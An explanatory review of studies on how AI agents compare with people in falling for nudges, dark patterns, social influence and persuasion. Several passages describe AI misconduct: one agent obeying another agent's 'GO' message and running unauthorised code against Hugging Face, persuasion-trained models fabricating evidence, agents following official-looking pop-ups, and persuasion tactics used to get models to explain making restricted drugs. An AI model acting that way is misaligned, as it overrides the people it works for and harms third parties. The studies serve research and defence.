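The people who failed often skimmed the page or followed habits from other websites. Some registered for an unnecessary account because they were used to sites that require one. The agents that failed sometimes noticed the problem but carried on with the task. One agent saw that a box for sharing information was already ticked and concluded that it didn't need to do anything. Another, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saw a duplicate item in the shopping basket and went to the checkout anyway, whereas 70% of people avoided the same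 trick.

Tang and colleagues found that agents rarely mentioned the manipulation when they avoided a dark pattern, so avoiding one did not mean that an agent had recognised it. GPT-4o, for example, avoided an emotional appeal by choosing the first reasonably priced item. The same rule might have led it to choose the promoted item if the page had listed that item first.

Agents supervised by a person avoided ten of the designs more often than people working alone did, four equally often and two less often. 80% of supervised agents avoided the harmful default, compared with 33% of people working alone, but only 25% avoided the unnecessary registration, compared with 40%. Supervision helped partly because participants stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. They also tended to look only at what the agent was doing, and one said of the other products on the page, "I did not even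 see other ones."

### Does more reasoning help?

If agents fail because they don't stop to think, letting them reason for longer should help, and in the prize game it mostly did. GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but less often than people did with medium reasoning. It took early suggestions 64% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it no longer differed significantly from people. Cherep and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's default trials cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning as with minimal, and about 100 times as much with medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, followed misleading highlights more often when it reasoned more.

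Cuvin and colleagues found the opposite with dark patterns. As they raised the reasoning limit of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the patterns' success rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, though additional reasoning made no difference with o3. The success rate also rose with model size, from 38.5% for the smallest version of Qwen 2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to 73.7% for the largest.

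The air fryer task shows how reasoning can backfire. A pop-up urged the agent to buy air fryer B before it disappeared. With the 256-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed this as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With the higher limit, it also closed the pop-up but later recalled the message, reasoned that it might point to a worthwhile product, and bought air fryer B.

The type of cue might explain the disagreement. More reasoning should weaken a default, which works when the agent doesn't consider the alternatives. It could strengthen a claim about popularity or scarcity, because such a claim gives the agent something to reason about. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini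 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories, with reasoning either off or set to a high level.

In one group, the shop preselected one product in each pair. In another, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent that ignored the nudge would choose the promoted one half the time. The results were:

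| Nudge | Chose the promoted product without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | About 50% |
| Default | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning therefore had opposite effects on the two nudges, as the theory predicts. However, the increase for the satisfaction label averaged only two percentage points, partly because almost every agent already followed it. The effects also varied widely between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of defaults from 84% to 48%, so the default no longer had any visible effect. It increased the satisfaction label's influence mainly in smaller models. For example, the share of GPT-5.4-mini agents choosing the promoted product rose from 91% to 99%. Halimeh and colleagues did not predict this difference by model size, and they treat it as tentative.

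The type of cue can't be the whole explanation. Early suggestions in the prize game also gave agents something to reason about, yet GPT-5 followed them less when it reasoned more. One difference is that agents could check a suggestion in the prize game by revealing what the other baskets contained, but had no way to check the satisfaction label in the grocery shop. Reasoning may help mainly when an agent can test a cue against other evidence. This is a hypothesis, since none of these studies directly varied whether agents could check a cue.

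Another part of the explanation may be that weak agents often fail before a dark pattern can affect them. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on websites with a single dark pattern and found that they fell for it 41% of the time on average. The two agents that did so most often, at 72% and 69%, were among the best at completing tasks. Some of the weaker agents got stuck or gave up before they reached the checkout page with the dark pattern. The study had no human participants.

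The DECEPTICON figures are consistent with the same effect. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks and fell for the dark pattern in 38.5%. Even if no attempt did both, these add up to only 50.2%, so at least 49.8% of its attempts did neither. The largest model completed 38.6% and fell for the dark pattern in 73.7%. These add up to more than 100%, so some attempts did both. Larger models may have fallen for more tricks partly because they got further through the websites, and the same may be true of Gemini 2.5 Flash with more reasoning.

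Pointing out the dark pattern worked better than extra reasoning. When Cuvin and colleagues used the agents' instructions to describe dark patterns and tell them to avoid them, the patterns' success rate against GPT-4o fell from 78.5% to 59.6%. Using a second model to identify the deceptive part of each page helped more, especially with urgency and social proof. It helped less with misleading wording and with tricks that took several steps to avoid.

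### Is following a nudge a mistake?

An agent that accepts a default may be making a sensible choice. In the prize game, the default basket was usually a good one to take because it held more prizes than any other. According to Cherep and colleagues, the four models that accepted every default earned about 180 points each, compared with 175 for people, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 points when it had to choose for itself, so accepting the default without looking was probably its best strategy.

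This behaviour is risky because such a model might accept a bad default just as readily. The random suggestions are a better test of this, because following them isn't a good strategy in general. With suggestions, people earned 171 to 174 points, while most models earned 137 to 166. But even without suggestions, several of these models earned less than people, so the gap doesn't measure how much the suggestions lowered their scores.

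The grocery experiment has a similar limitation. The agents chose the preselected product 92% of the time instead of 50%, so the default had a large effect. But the user had expressed no preference between the two products, so keeping the default was not a mistake. Halimeh and colleagues also report that the agents responded more strongly than people did in the 2021 experiment on which the study was modeled, but they did not test new human participants alongside the agents.

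Dark patterns are a clearer case than nudges because the outcome goes against what the user wants. If the user asks for a bouquet and the agent also buys a preselected vase, the agent has made a mistake, however it reached that decision. People often make this kind of mistake too. In DECEPTICON, sneaking fooled people more than any other dark pattern, and in SusBench, people missed most of the harmful preselected options.

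Cuvin and colleagues suspect that obstruction works so well because models have learned to follow instructions, including official-looking ones in pop-ups. Better judgement about products wouldn't stop agents from obeying such instructions, but requiring them to ask the user before accepting extra charges might.

A user's stated preferences can also change how much a nudge matters. In the shopping experiment, Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, and the effect of the nudge almost disappeared. When told that the user valued expert recommendations highly, the agents followed them nearly every time. Stating a preference could therefore protect users from nudges they can anticipate, but the agents tended to follow the stated preference and ignore almost everything else, even when this meant paying more or choosing a product with a lower rating.

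## Are agents swayed more than people by what others choose?

In one of the shopping tests, claims that many others had bought an item swayed most agents but few people. Such claims are social signals, which tell someone how many others hold a view or have made a choice. Two studies have compared how strongly language models and people respond to social signals on the same questions, and most of the models followed others more than people did. However, all of these models were role-playing as people. When models answer factual questions as themselves, they sometimes follow a majority less often than people do.

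### The adoption threshold

An adoption threshold is the share of others who must have adopted something before a given person or agent adopts it. Suppose a new messaging app is worth v to someone on its own merits, and keeping the current app is worth u. Let s be the share of the person's friends who use the new app, from 0 to 1, and let w be the extra value the app would have if all of them used it. Switching is then worth v + w·s, so the person switches when

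v + w·s ≥ u

which rearranges to

s ≥ (u − v)/w.

The right-hand side is the threshold. As a made-up example, if the gap u − v is 0.6 and w is 1, the person switches once 60% of their friends have switched. If w is 2, the person switches at 30%.

Someone who already prefers the new app switches whatever their friends do. Someone whose gap is larger than w never switches, because even unanimous friends wouldn't add enough value. Friends' choices only matter to people between these extremes. A higher w lowers their thresholds and also lets friends sway some people who would otherwise never switch. For example, someone with a gap of 1.5 never switches when w is 1, but when w is 2, they switch once 75% of their friends have.

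An agent can have a low threshold without being easily swayed by others. If it likes the new app, its gap is small and so its threshold is low, even if w is ordinary. To find out whether agents follow others more than people do, researchers need to estimate w itself.

*Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani, 2024) reports two online experiments that measured how much people are swayed by what others choose. In the first, 296 participants chose which of several carbon-capture policies they would support, if any. The policies differed in features such as cost, start date and distance from people's homes, and in the percentage of peers who supported them. In the second, 300 participants chose which messaging app they would consider installing, if any. The apps differed in features such as video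 calls, and in the percentage of friends who already used them. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each of these factors influenced each participant.

The resulting thresholds predicted choices that the researchers had held back from the analysis significantly better than random thresholds did, although that is a low bar. The choices were hypothetical, and participants saw a percentage instead of watching friends change their behaviour. idw's *Why Some People Change Only When Enough Others Do* (2026), a press release about the study, acknowledges that real social dynamics are more complex.

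Others' choices could affect far fewer decisions about policies than about apps. Only 20% of the pairings of a person with a policy had a threshold between 0 and 1, compared with 61% of the pairings of a person with an app. In the rest, the person would choose the same way however many others had adopted the policy or app. One likely reason for the difference is that a messaging app becomes more useful as friends join it, while a policy costs the same however popular it is.

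### Five models make the same choices

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, gave the same tasks to language models. They compared the models with 277 people in the policy task and 284 in the app task, and each simulated participant played a particular real one. The 2026 version of the study, for the journal *npj Complexity*, covers five models. In the policy task, the social signal had the following share of the total weight that each chooser put on all the features:

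| Chooser | Weight on the social signal |
|---|---|
| People | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.1% |
| Gemini | 32.4% |
| Claude | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.8% |

Four of the five models gave the social signal more weight than people did, and GPT-3.5 gave it almost four times as much. The differences between models are larger than the difference between people and most of the models. The personas can't explain the differences between models, because every model used the same ones. Five models from four developers are too few to establish that newer models follow others less, as the comparison between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-5 mini (2025) might suggest.

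GPT-5 mini's share is slightly below the human one, yet Hitz and colleagues found that it responded more than people to a small increase in the social signal. These can both be true because each share is a percentage of the total value that all the features together can add, and that total can differ between models and people. For example, going from no support to full support might add 1.3 points to a policy's value for a person, out of a possible 10, which is a share of 13%. For a model, it might add 2 points out of a possible 17, which is a share of 11.8%. Each extra percentage point of support would then add about 50% more to the policy's value for the model than for the person, even though the model's share is smaller.

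GPT-5 mini may look more responsive at the margin partly because its choices are more consistent than a person's. Methods that estimate values from choices generally produce larger values for every feature when the chooser is more consistent. If the gap u − v and the weight w both double, the threshold stays the same, so greater responsiveness doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 mini has lower thresholds.

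### From single choices to networks

A modest difference in thresholds can matter more in a network, where each adoption brings others closer to their own thresholds. Suppose a person will switch apps once two of their five friends have. One friend has switched, and a second is waiting for 60% of their own friends to switch, but only 40% have. An agent with a threshold of 30% in the second friend's place would switch immediately. The person would then switch too, even though their own threshold hasn't changed.

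Hitz and colleagues ran 155,520 simulations on 18 friendship networks from American schools to test how far such effects spread. In such simulations, a few members adopt at the start, and others follow once enough of their contacts have adopted. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of a network, support for policies was 1.14 times as high as without agents, and switching to a new app was 2.22 times as common.

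The difference between policies and apps fits the human experiments. If most people have already made up their minds about a policy, extra support from agents can't change much. But multiples can exaggerate such contrasts. For example, a rise from 50% to 57% is a multiple of 1.14 and a rise from 10% to 22.2% is a multiple of 2.22, but the second rise is less than twice the first in percentage points.

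These figures also come from the model that weighted the social signal most heavily in the policy task. Networks containing newer models would probably show a smaller amplifier effect, though its size also depends on how much the agents initially like the product.

### Moving towards other people's beliefs

The second comparison concerns political beliefs. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, reran an earlier experiment with AI models. In the original, people rated a statement about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), saw how several others had rated it and could then change their own rating. Twelve open-weight models played 341 of these participants, using their demographic details and personality scores. Each simulated participant saw the same ratings from others as the real one had. Each completed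 three rounds, which gave 1,023 cases.

For each case, the researchers calculated how far the neighbours' average was from the first rating and how far the rating then moved. The correlation between the two was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The exception was Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, for which the correlation was close to zero (−0.02).

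The reasoning models averaged 0.37 and the others 0.47, but most of that gap comes from Qwen3 4B. Without it, the reasoning models average 0.45, so the gap is weak evidence that reasoning makes models more independent.

A correlation measures how reliably ratings move towards the neighbours, not how far they move. Someone who always moves a tenth of the way would have a higher correlation than someone who occasionally adopts the group's view completely. However, people changed their ratings less on average than the models did, so the models seem to have been more changeable in this experiment.

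The prompt may explain part of the difference. It contained instructions to answer "considering your own persona and your observed neighbor opinions" and to give a short rationale "explaining your update". The human participants merely had the option to change their rating. A model that follows instructions could easily treat this prompt as a request to change its answer.

The reasoning models also began with lower ratings than people, averaging 1.45 compared with 2.25. Two thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at recognising the false ones. If so, some of these models had further to move, and moving towards their neighbours sometimes meant giving up a more accurate answer.

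### When models answer as themselves

Both studies had models imitate people, so they are weak evidence of how easily the models themselves are led. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models without giving them human characters to play. The questions each had one right answer and were mostly about science and logic. After a model had answered a question correctly alone, it saw the question again in a new session, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants, all scripted by the researchers.

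The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when they explained their reasoning first. In Solomon Asch's 1951 psychology experiment, people gave in to a unanimous wrong majority about 32% of the time. The comparison is loose, since Asch's participants judged line lengths and answered aloud in front of others. Still, it doesn't support the idea that models always follow a majority more than people do.

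Unlike the choice tasks, these questions had right answers. Soffer and colleagues found that each model followed the majority most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. No feature of a policy or an app proves that it is the right choice, so others' choices may have more influence in the choice tasks. Similarly, promotional lines affected some shopping agents much more when the products had the same price and rating.

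But Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found a much higher rate in six smaller open-weight models. After each model answered a question, they showed it six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and then asked again. When the lines were attributed to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, the models abandoned 57.4% of their correct answers. Asch's figure is far below that, though still far above Soffer and colleagues'. With results this far apart, a single "conformity rate" for language models would mean little. It isn't clear what explains the gap, because the two studies used different models and questions, and Hu and Qu's models saw their own first answer again before the second attempt.

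Hu and Qu also tested the models with the six lines stating the answer but not who had given it. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, more than when people were named. They abandoned only 10.3% when asked to check their answer without being given another, and 79.4% when the other answer was attributed to a panel of expert professors. Much of what looks like following others may therefore be a response to repeated text.

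Repetition can't explain the results of the policy and app tasks, where the social signal was a percentage. But a model might still choose an app marked 80% over one marked 40% without being swayed by other people, if it treats the higher number as a sign of quality, as it might a product rating. One way to check would be to give the same percentages a meaning unrelated to other people.

Models also seem to respond differently from people when one member of the group disagrees with the majority. In Asch's experiment, a single ally who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues placed an ally in groups whose members shared a label with the model, such as "AI assistant". The models followed the majority 16.7% of the time without an ally, 16.4% with an ally who had the same label as the rest, and 21.4% with an ally who had a different label.

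### When networks change and people notice the agents

The school networks in the simulations were fixed, so nobody could drop a friend who kept promoting a new app. On a real platform, people can unfollow accounts, and agents may choose whom to follow. Proma and colleagues had participants choose whose answers they wanted to see in future. Of the nine models that could complete this stage, seven chose people whose views were further from their own starting position than the human participants did. Agents that choose their own contacts might therefore meet more disagreement and have more chances to change their views. The study didn't test this, because each round started afresh and the neighbours' answers were recorded from real people.

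The simulations also assumed that people respond to an artificial contact exactly as they do to a human one. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against this. The researchers put people and agents running a 2025 Qwen model into groups of 24, without revealing who was artificial. In each of 40 rounds, the members paired up at random, described the same abstract shape and then saw their partner's description. Afterwards, the researchers showed people some exchanges and asked them to judge whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and to say how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording.

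People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI. This reluctance disappeared in groups where 75% of the members were agents, but each of those groups had only six people. It is also unclear which caused which, since people may have guessed that a description came from an AI because they disliked it.

If people do discount agents, the amplifier effect shrinks. For example, suppose a person with ten contacts will switch to a new app once 40% of them have adopted it. Four have, and three of those four are agents. The person switches if they count everyone equally, but not if they count each agent as half a person, because that lowers the share to 25%.

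In the early rounds of the description game, people adopted their partners' wording more than the agents did, the opposite of what the policy and app tasks suggest. The agents' descriptions resembled one another from the start and changed less over the game. Adding agents didn't steadily increase agreement. Compared with all-human groups, final descriptions were 8% more similar when an eighth of the members were agents, but 23% less similar when a third were. A likely reason is that the agents brought their own preferred descriptions, whereas in the simulations they could only join or ignore what others were already adopting.

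Agents seem less inclined than people to discount the answers of other AIs. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that nine "friends", nine human experts or nine other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The models gave about the same weight to friends as to other language models, and much more to experts. On reading-comprehension questions, they matched a wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it came from experts and 16.0% when it came from language models. They got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without any advice, so the other language models had only a small effect.

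In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models that knew they were AI followed a wrong majority of AI assistants 17.4% of the time and a wrong majority of people 11.8% of the time. Labelling artificial accounts would therefore probably slow adoption more among the people in a mixed network than among the agents.

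## Which arguments and tactics change an agent's mind?

Besides telling language models what others have chosen, researchers have tried to persuade them with appeals to authority, deadlines, evidence and simple disagreement. Most of the models often give in. Which tactic works depends heavily on the model and the task, and an argument's success seems to depend more on the model receiving it than on the model making it.

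### Seven tactics from human psychology

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups persuasion tactics under seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested all seven on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In 28,000 conversations, they asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, both of which developers train it to refuse. Half the conversations used one of the tactics, and half used a similar control prompt. In the authority test, for example, the user said a famous AI developer had promised that the model would help. In the control, the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI.

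Persuasion tactics raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%, according to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025). The increase was similar for both requests tested, from 28.1% to 67.4% for the one involving an insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the one involving a drug.

A follow-up, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, used three reasoning models from 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations about making six regulated substances, the tactics raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The results for each tactic were:

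| Tactic | Insult, GPT-4o mini (control → tactic) | Drugs, three 2025 models (control → tactic) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment: the model first grants a milder request | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity: the request comes from "family" | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof: others often do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Authority: an expert backs or makes the request | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
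| Scarcity: time is running out | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Liking: the user praises the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity: the user has done the model a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |

Meincke and colleagues warn that these figures don't show which tactics are strongest in general. Scarcity added 72 percentage points in the first study but only 9 in the second, which used different models, requests and wording. Compliance also varied widely between control prompts. GPT-4o mini insulted the user in 2% of the unity controls but in 90% of the social proof controls, where it was told that 8% of other models had complied. Small changes to a supposedly neutral prompt may therefore affect compliance as much as the tactic does.

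Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. Cialdini argues that it works on people because they want to act consistently with what they have already done. It may work on language models simply because their first compliant answer is still in the context window and they tend to continue patterns there. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Meincke and colleagues think the effect was smaller in the second study partly because the models could reason and partly because insulting the user is an easier request. The models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the tactic, as in "The user is trying to butter me up". But compliance with the drug request in the first study also rose by 38 points, so the easier insult request can't account for much of the difference.

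Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", and the results show that tactics known to work on people can also work on models. But neither study gave the same requests to people, so we don't know whether people would have responded more or less strongly, or whether the same tactics would have worked best on them. The studies also measured willingness to grant a request, and a model can grant a request without changing its view.

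Authority and urgency can combine to influence an agent, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) describes one agent that had initially reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code. Because the message contained no argument, the first agent seems to have obeyed an agent with no authority to instruct it rather than been persuaded.

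### Arguments over several turns

Debates between models test whether persuasion changes a model's views as well as its willingness to help. In *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), one model argued for a claim while another rated its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The claims were 961 opinions on questions such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. The persuader could send either one message or up to four.

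The study's measure of susceptibility divides the change in agreement by the largest change possible. If agreement rises from s₀ to s₁, the score is

(s₁ − s₀)/(5 − s₀).

If agreement falls, the denominator is s₀ − 1 and the score is negative, which indicates backfire. A listener that moves from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, while one that moves from 4 to 5 scores 1, so a listener that becomes surer of its existing view can look more persuadable than one that changes sides.

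Resistance to persuasion depended heavily on the type of claim. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were more than 50% more resistant to false answers than the next most resistant model, but they were more flexible about opinions. Models generally became more susceptible with more messages, although the first two usually had the most effect. On opinions, GPT-4o was the most resistant model after one message, but GPT-4o mini was more resistant after several. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings may not apply to current ones.

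People took part only as judges. Twelve graduate students read 125 of the conversations and judged whether the listening model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Their judgments matched the model's own rating 76% of the time. This suggests that the ratings describe the models' messages fairly well, but it doesn't show how much the same arguments would have persuaded people.

Another test in the study hints that different arguments may persuade people and models. Bozdag and colleagues showed models pairs of arguments that people had rated for persuasiveness, and asked which was more persuasive. GPT-4o agreed with people's ratings 54.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 51.6% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 49.3%, where guessing would give 50%. This is only indirect evidence, because a model could respond to the same arguments as people without being able to pick them out.

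Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested how long models keep giving a correct answer under persuasion. Six models, mostly from 2024, answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a text was hateful. They then read up to four messages in which GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers asked the question again but left the reply out of the conversation, so that it couldn't influence later turns.

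The table shows how often each model avoided switching from a correct answer to a wrong one:

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 43% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% | 29% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 13% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 2% | 5% |

The smallest model changed almost all of its correct answers, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. But larger models weren't always more resistant. Qwen 2.5 7B was more resistant on average than a version ten times its size.

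Huang and colleagues also added tactics to the arguments, and some made models more resistant. Attributing the message to a supervisor raised Mistral 7B's resistance on general knowledge from 9% to 27%, and polite wording raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 4% to 24%. The supervisor label lowered GPT-4o mini's resistance by only 1 to 7 points, even though an appeal to authority had made the same model more than twice as likely to insult a user. The two appeals used different authorities, but the contrast suggests that a tactic can make a model more likely to comply with a request without making it much more likely to change an answer.

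When Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence with each answer, resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and topic. It fell by an average of 19 points for GPT-4o mini, but rose by 36 points for Mistral 7B on general knowledge when the messages used no added tactic. Research on people suggests that repeatedly expressing an attitude strengthens it, so models may differ from people here, although no people took part in the experiment.

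An instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments worked better. On questions where models had previously been persuaded, it raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60% to 95% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 13% to 39%. However, every message in the experiment argued for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments, good and bad, would have scored 100%.

Persuaders can also learn from experience. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models, rewarding them only for shifting a receiver's beliefs. After training, the models fabricated evidence more than four times as often as before. Because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, fabrication probably helped them to persuade, although it could have been a side effect of other changes. In the British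 experiment with human participants, by contrast, telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

### When two agents disagree

Agents that work together often have to settle disagreements without anyone trying to persuade them. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, studied the simplest case, in which one model sees that another has reached the opposite answer. They tested seven open-weight models, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, on almost 239,000 short texts. The models classified reviews as positive or negative, answered yes-or-no common-sense questions, or judged whether comments were sarcastic.

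In the first round, two models labelled the same text independently and each gave a short explanation. In the second, one of them, the judge, saw its own label and explanation next to those of the other, the peer. The researchers selected cases in which the two labels differed and asked the judge to reconsider. They ran each round ten times per text, so that they could measure a change in probability. The shift is

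Δ = p(peer's label after seeing the peer's answer) − p(peer's label alone).

Suppose a judge working alone labels a comment sarcastic in one of ten runs, but does so in eight of ten after reading a peer's "sarcastic" label. The shift is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The influence score averages the positive shifts, after adjusting for cases in which the judge's starting rate was already high and so could rise less. A separate score covers negative shifts, where the judge becomes less likely to give the peer's label.

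Most pairs of models had influence scores above 0.5, and many were above 0.75. Judges almost never changed their labels when the peer agreed with them, so being asked to reconsider doesn't seem to explain these scores. When both models came from the same family, the smaller one was often as influential as the larger one, although small Qwen models had little effect on large Qwen judges.

The choice of judge affected average scores more than the choice of peer, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between judges and 0.10 between peers. Google's Gemma 3 27B was the most easily influenced judge on all three tasks, averaging 0.78 to 0.89, whichever model disagreed with it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged only 0.28 as a judge on sarcasm but was highly persuasive as a peer. For someone building a system of agents, the choice of which model receives messages may therefore matter more than which one sends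 them.

Judges that answered more consistently on their own were more susceptible to persuasion (a correlation of 0.61 across models and tasks), although this rests on only four models and three tasks. In the sarcasm task, Gemma's label for nearly every comment stayed the same across all ten solo runs, yet Gemma changed its answers the most. One reason may be that consistency is a poor measure of confidence. Gemma labelled about 92% of the comments as sarcastic in every run, when only about half of them were. It seems to have been repeating a default answer that it had little basis to defend.

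The quality of the explanation mattered, at least for some pairs. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the labels and explanations, so each judge saw its own answer as the peer's and the peer's as its own. Both Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b still tended to favour the answer gpt-oss-20b had written. Its explanations averaged 23 words and gave reasons, while Llama's averaged seven and often just restated the label.

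But a bare label could also be persuasive. When the researchers removed all explanations, Qwen 2.5 72B's influence score as a judge of Llama's answers rose from 0.13 to 0.53. With the roles reversed, Llama's score fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.45. Removing explanations took away the judge's own reasons as well as the peer's, so explanations may help some judges keep their own answers.

Disagreement backfired in about 15% of cases for sarcasm, 12% for common sense and 7% for reviews, but this may come from the study's design rather than stubbornness. Suppose a judge calls a comment sarcastic in half of its solo runs. In the second round, the prompt shows it a run in which it said "not sarcastic", next to a peer's answer of "sarcastic". If the judge now says "not sarcastic" more than half of the time, this counts as backfire, even if it is only repeating its own earlier answer.

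This seems to have happened with Qwen 2.5 72B, the judge with the strongest backfire. When the researchers removed its earlier answer from the prompt, its backfire score against Llama shrank from −0.58 to −0.03, and its influence score rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Llama's scores barely changed in the same test, so its backfire needs another explanation.

These results come from a study that tested compressed versions of open-weight models, used a single exchange, and covered only cases of disagreement. The study had no human judges, and it can't show whether a judge that changes its answer would go on to convince others.

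### Can agents tell good advice from bad?

In the peer study, hearing a different answer made judges more accurate at detecting sarcasm but generally less accurate on reviews. A good agent would change its mind about sarcasm but not about reviews. Robinson and colleagues call this vigilance, the ability to know which information to use and which to discard.

Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, did tasks based on real dangers. The agents had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four code changes would fix a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agent advice, with secret instructions either to help or to steer the agent away from the best choice.

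Without advice, the models' average success rates were between 67% and 74% across the tasks. Helpful advice raised success by 19.9 percentage points on average, and harmful advice lowered it by 40.6. Doing well alone didn't reliably protect a model from bad advice. Harmful advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success by 75 points in the website task but only 10 in the code task. Helpful advice raised its success by just 3 points on average. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only 24 tasks.

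In a separate version of the experiment, Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). On average, the agents rated harmful advice −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. The researchers conclude that agents can recognise bad advice but don't check it because they trust the adviser too readily.

That fits the averages, but so does another explanation. Agents may have rated most harmful advice poorly and followed mainly the pieces they rated well. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that agents followed the same pieces of advice they had rated as harmful.

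Robinson and colleagues tested two remedies. One was a warning in the system prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, rates the advised action in a separate context, where the adviser's wording can't influence the rating. Combining the study's averages gives the following changes from the unadvised success rate, in percentage points:

| Protection | With harmful advice | With helpful advice |
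|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The harness prevented most of the harm, but it also gave up most of the benefit. Its formula explains why. It keeps a trust score λ for the adviser, which starts at 0.5, and compares it with τ, the agent's usual success rate. If the adviser and the agent prefer different actions, the agent follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ. With the study's settings, one piece of advice with a positive rating v changes the trust score to

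λ = 0.5 + 0.25v².

An agent with a success rate of 0.7 follows advice only if the advice is rated above about 0.89. Helpful advice has an average rating of 0.54, which gives a trust score of only 0.57. In tasks with a single decision, such as choosing a listing, the harness therefore mostly makes the agent ignore its adviser. An agent that usually fails without advice would have a lower τ and would follow advice more often.

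No people did these tasks, so the nearest human comparison is the paid quiz by Liu and colleagues. In that quiz, people who knew they might be misled lost 15 points when Claude argued for wrong answers and gained 12 when it argued for right ones. The warned agents lost more from bad advice and gained less from good advice than those people did. This is weak evidence that people are more vigilant, because the quiz used different questions, an older model as the persuader and only two options per question.

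### Do persuaded agents work differently afterwards?

A changed answer matters more if it also changes what an agent does later. Geng and colleagues found such changes in behavior on tasks related to the disputed claim. Jeong and colleagues looked for effects on unrelated work. Their agents, mainly running GPT-4.1 nano, had a persuasive conversation, a neutral one or none, and then wrote code or researched a topic online.

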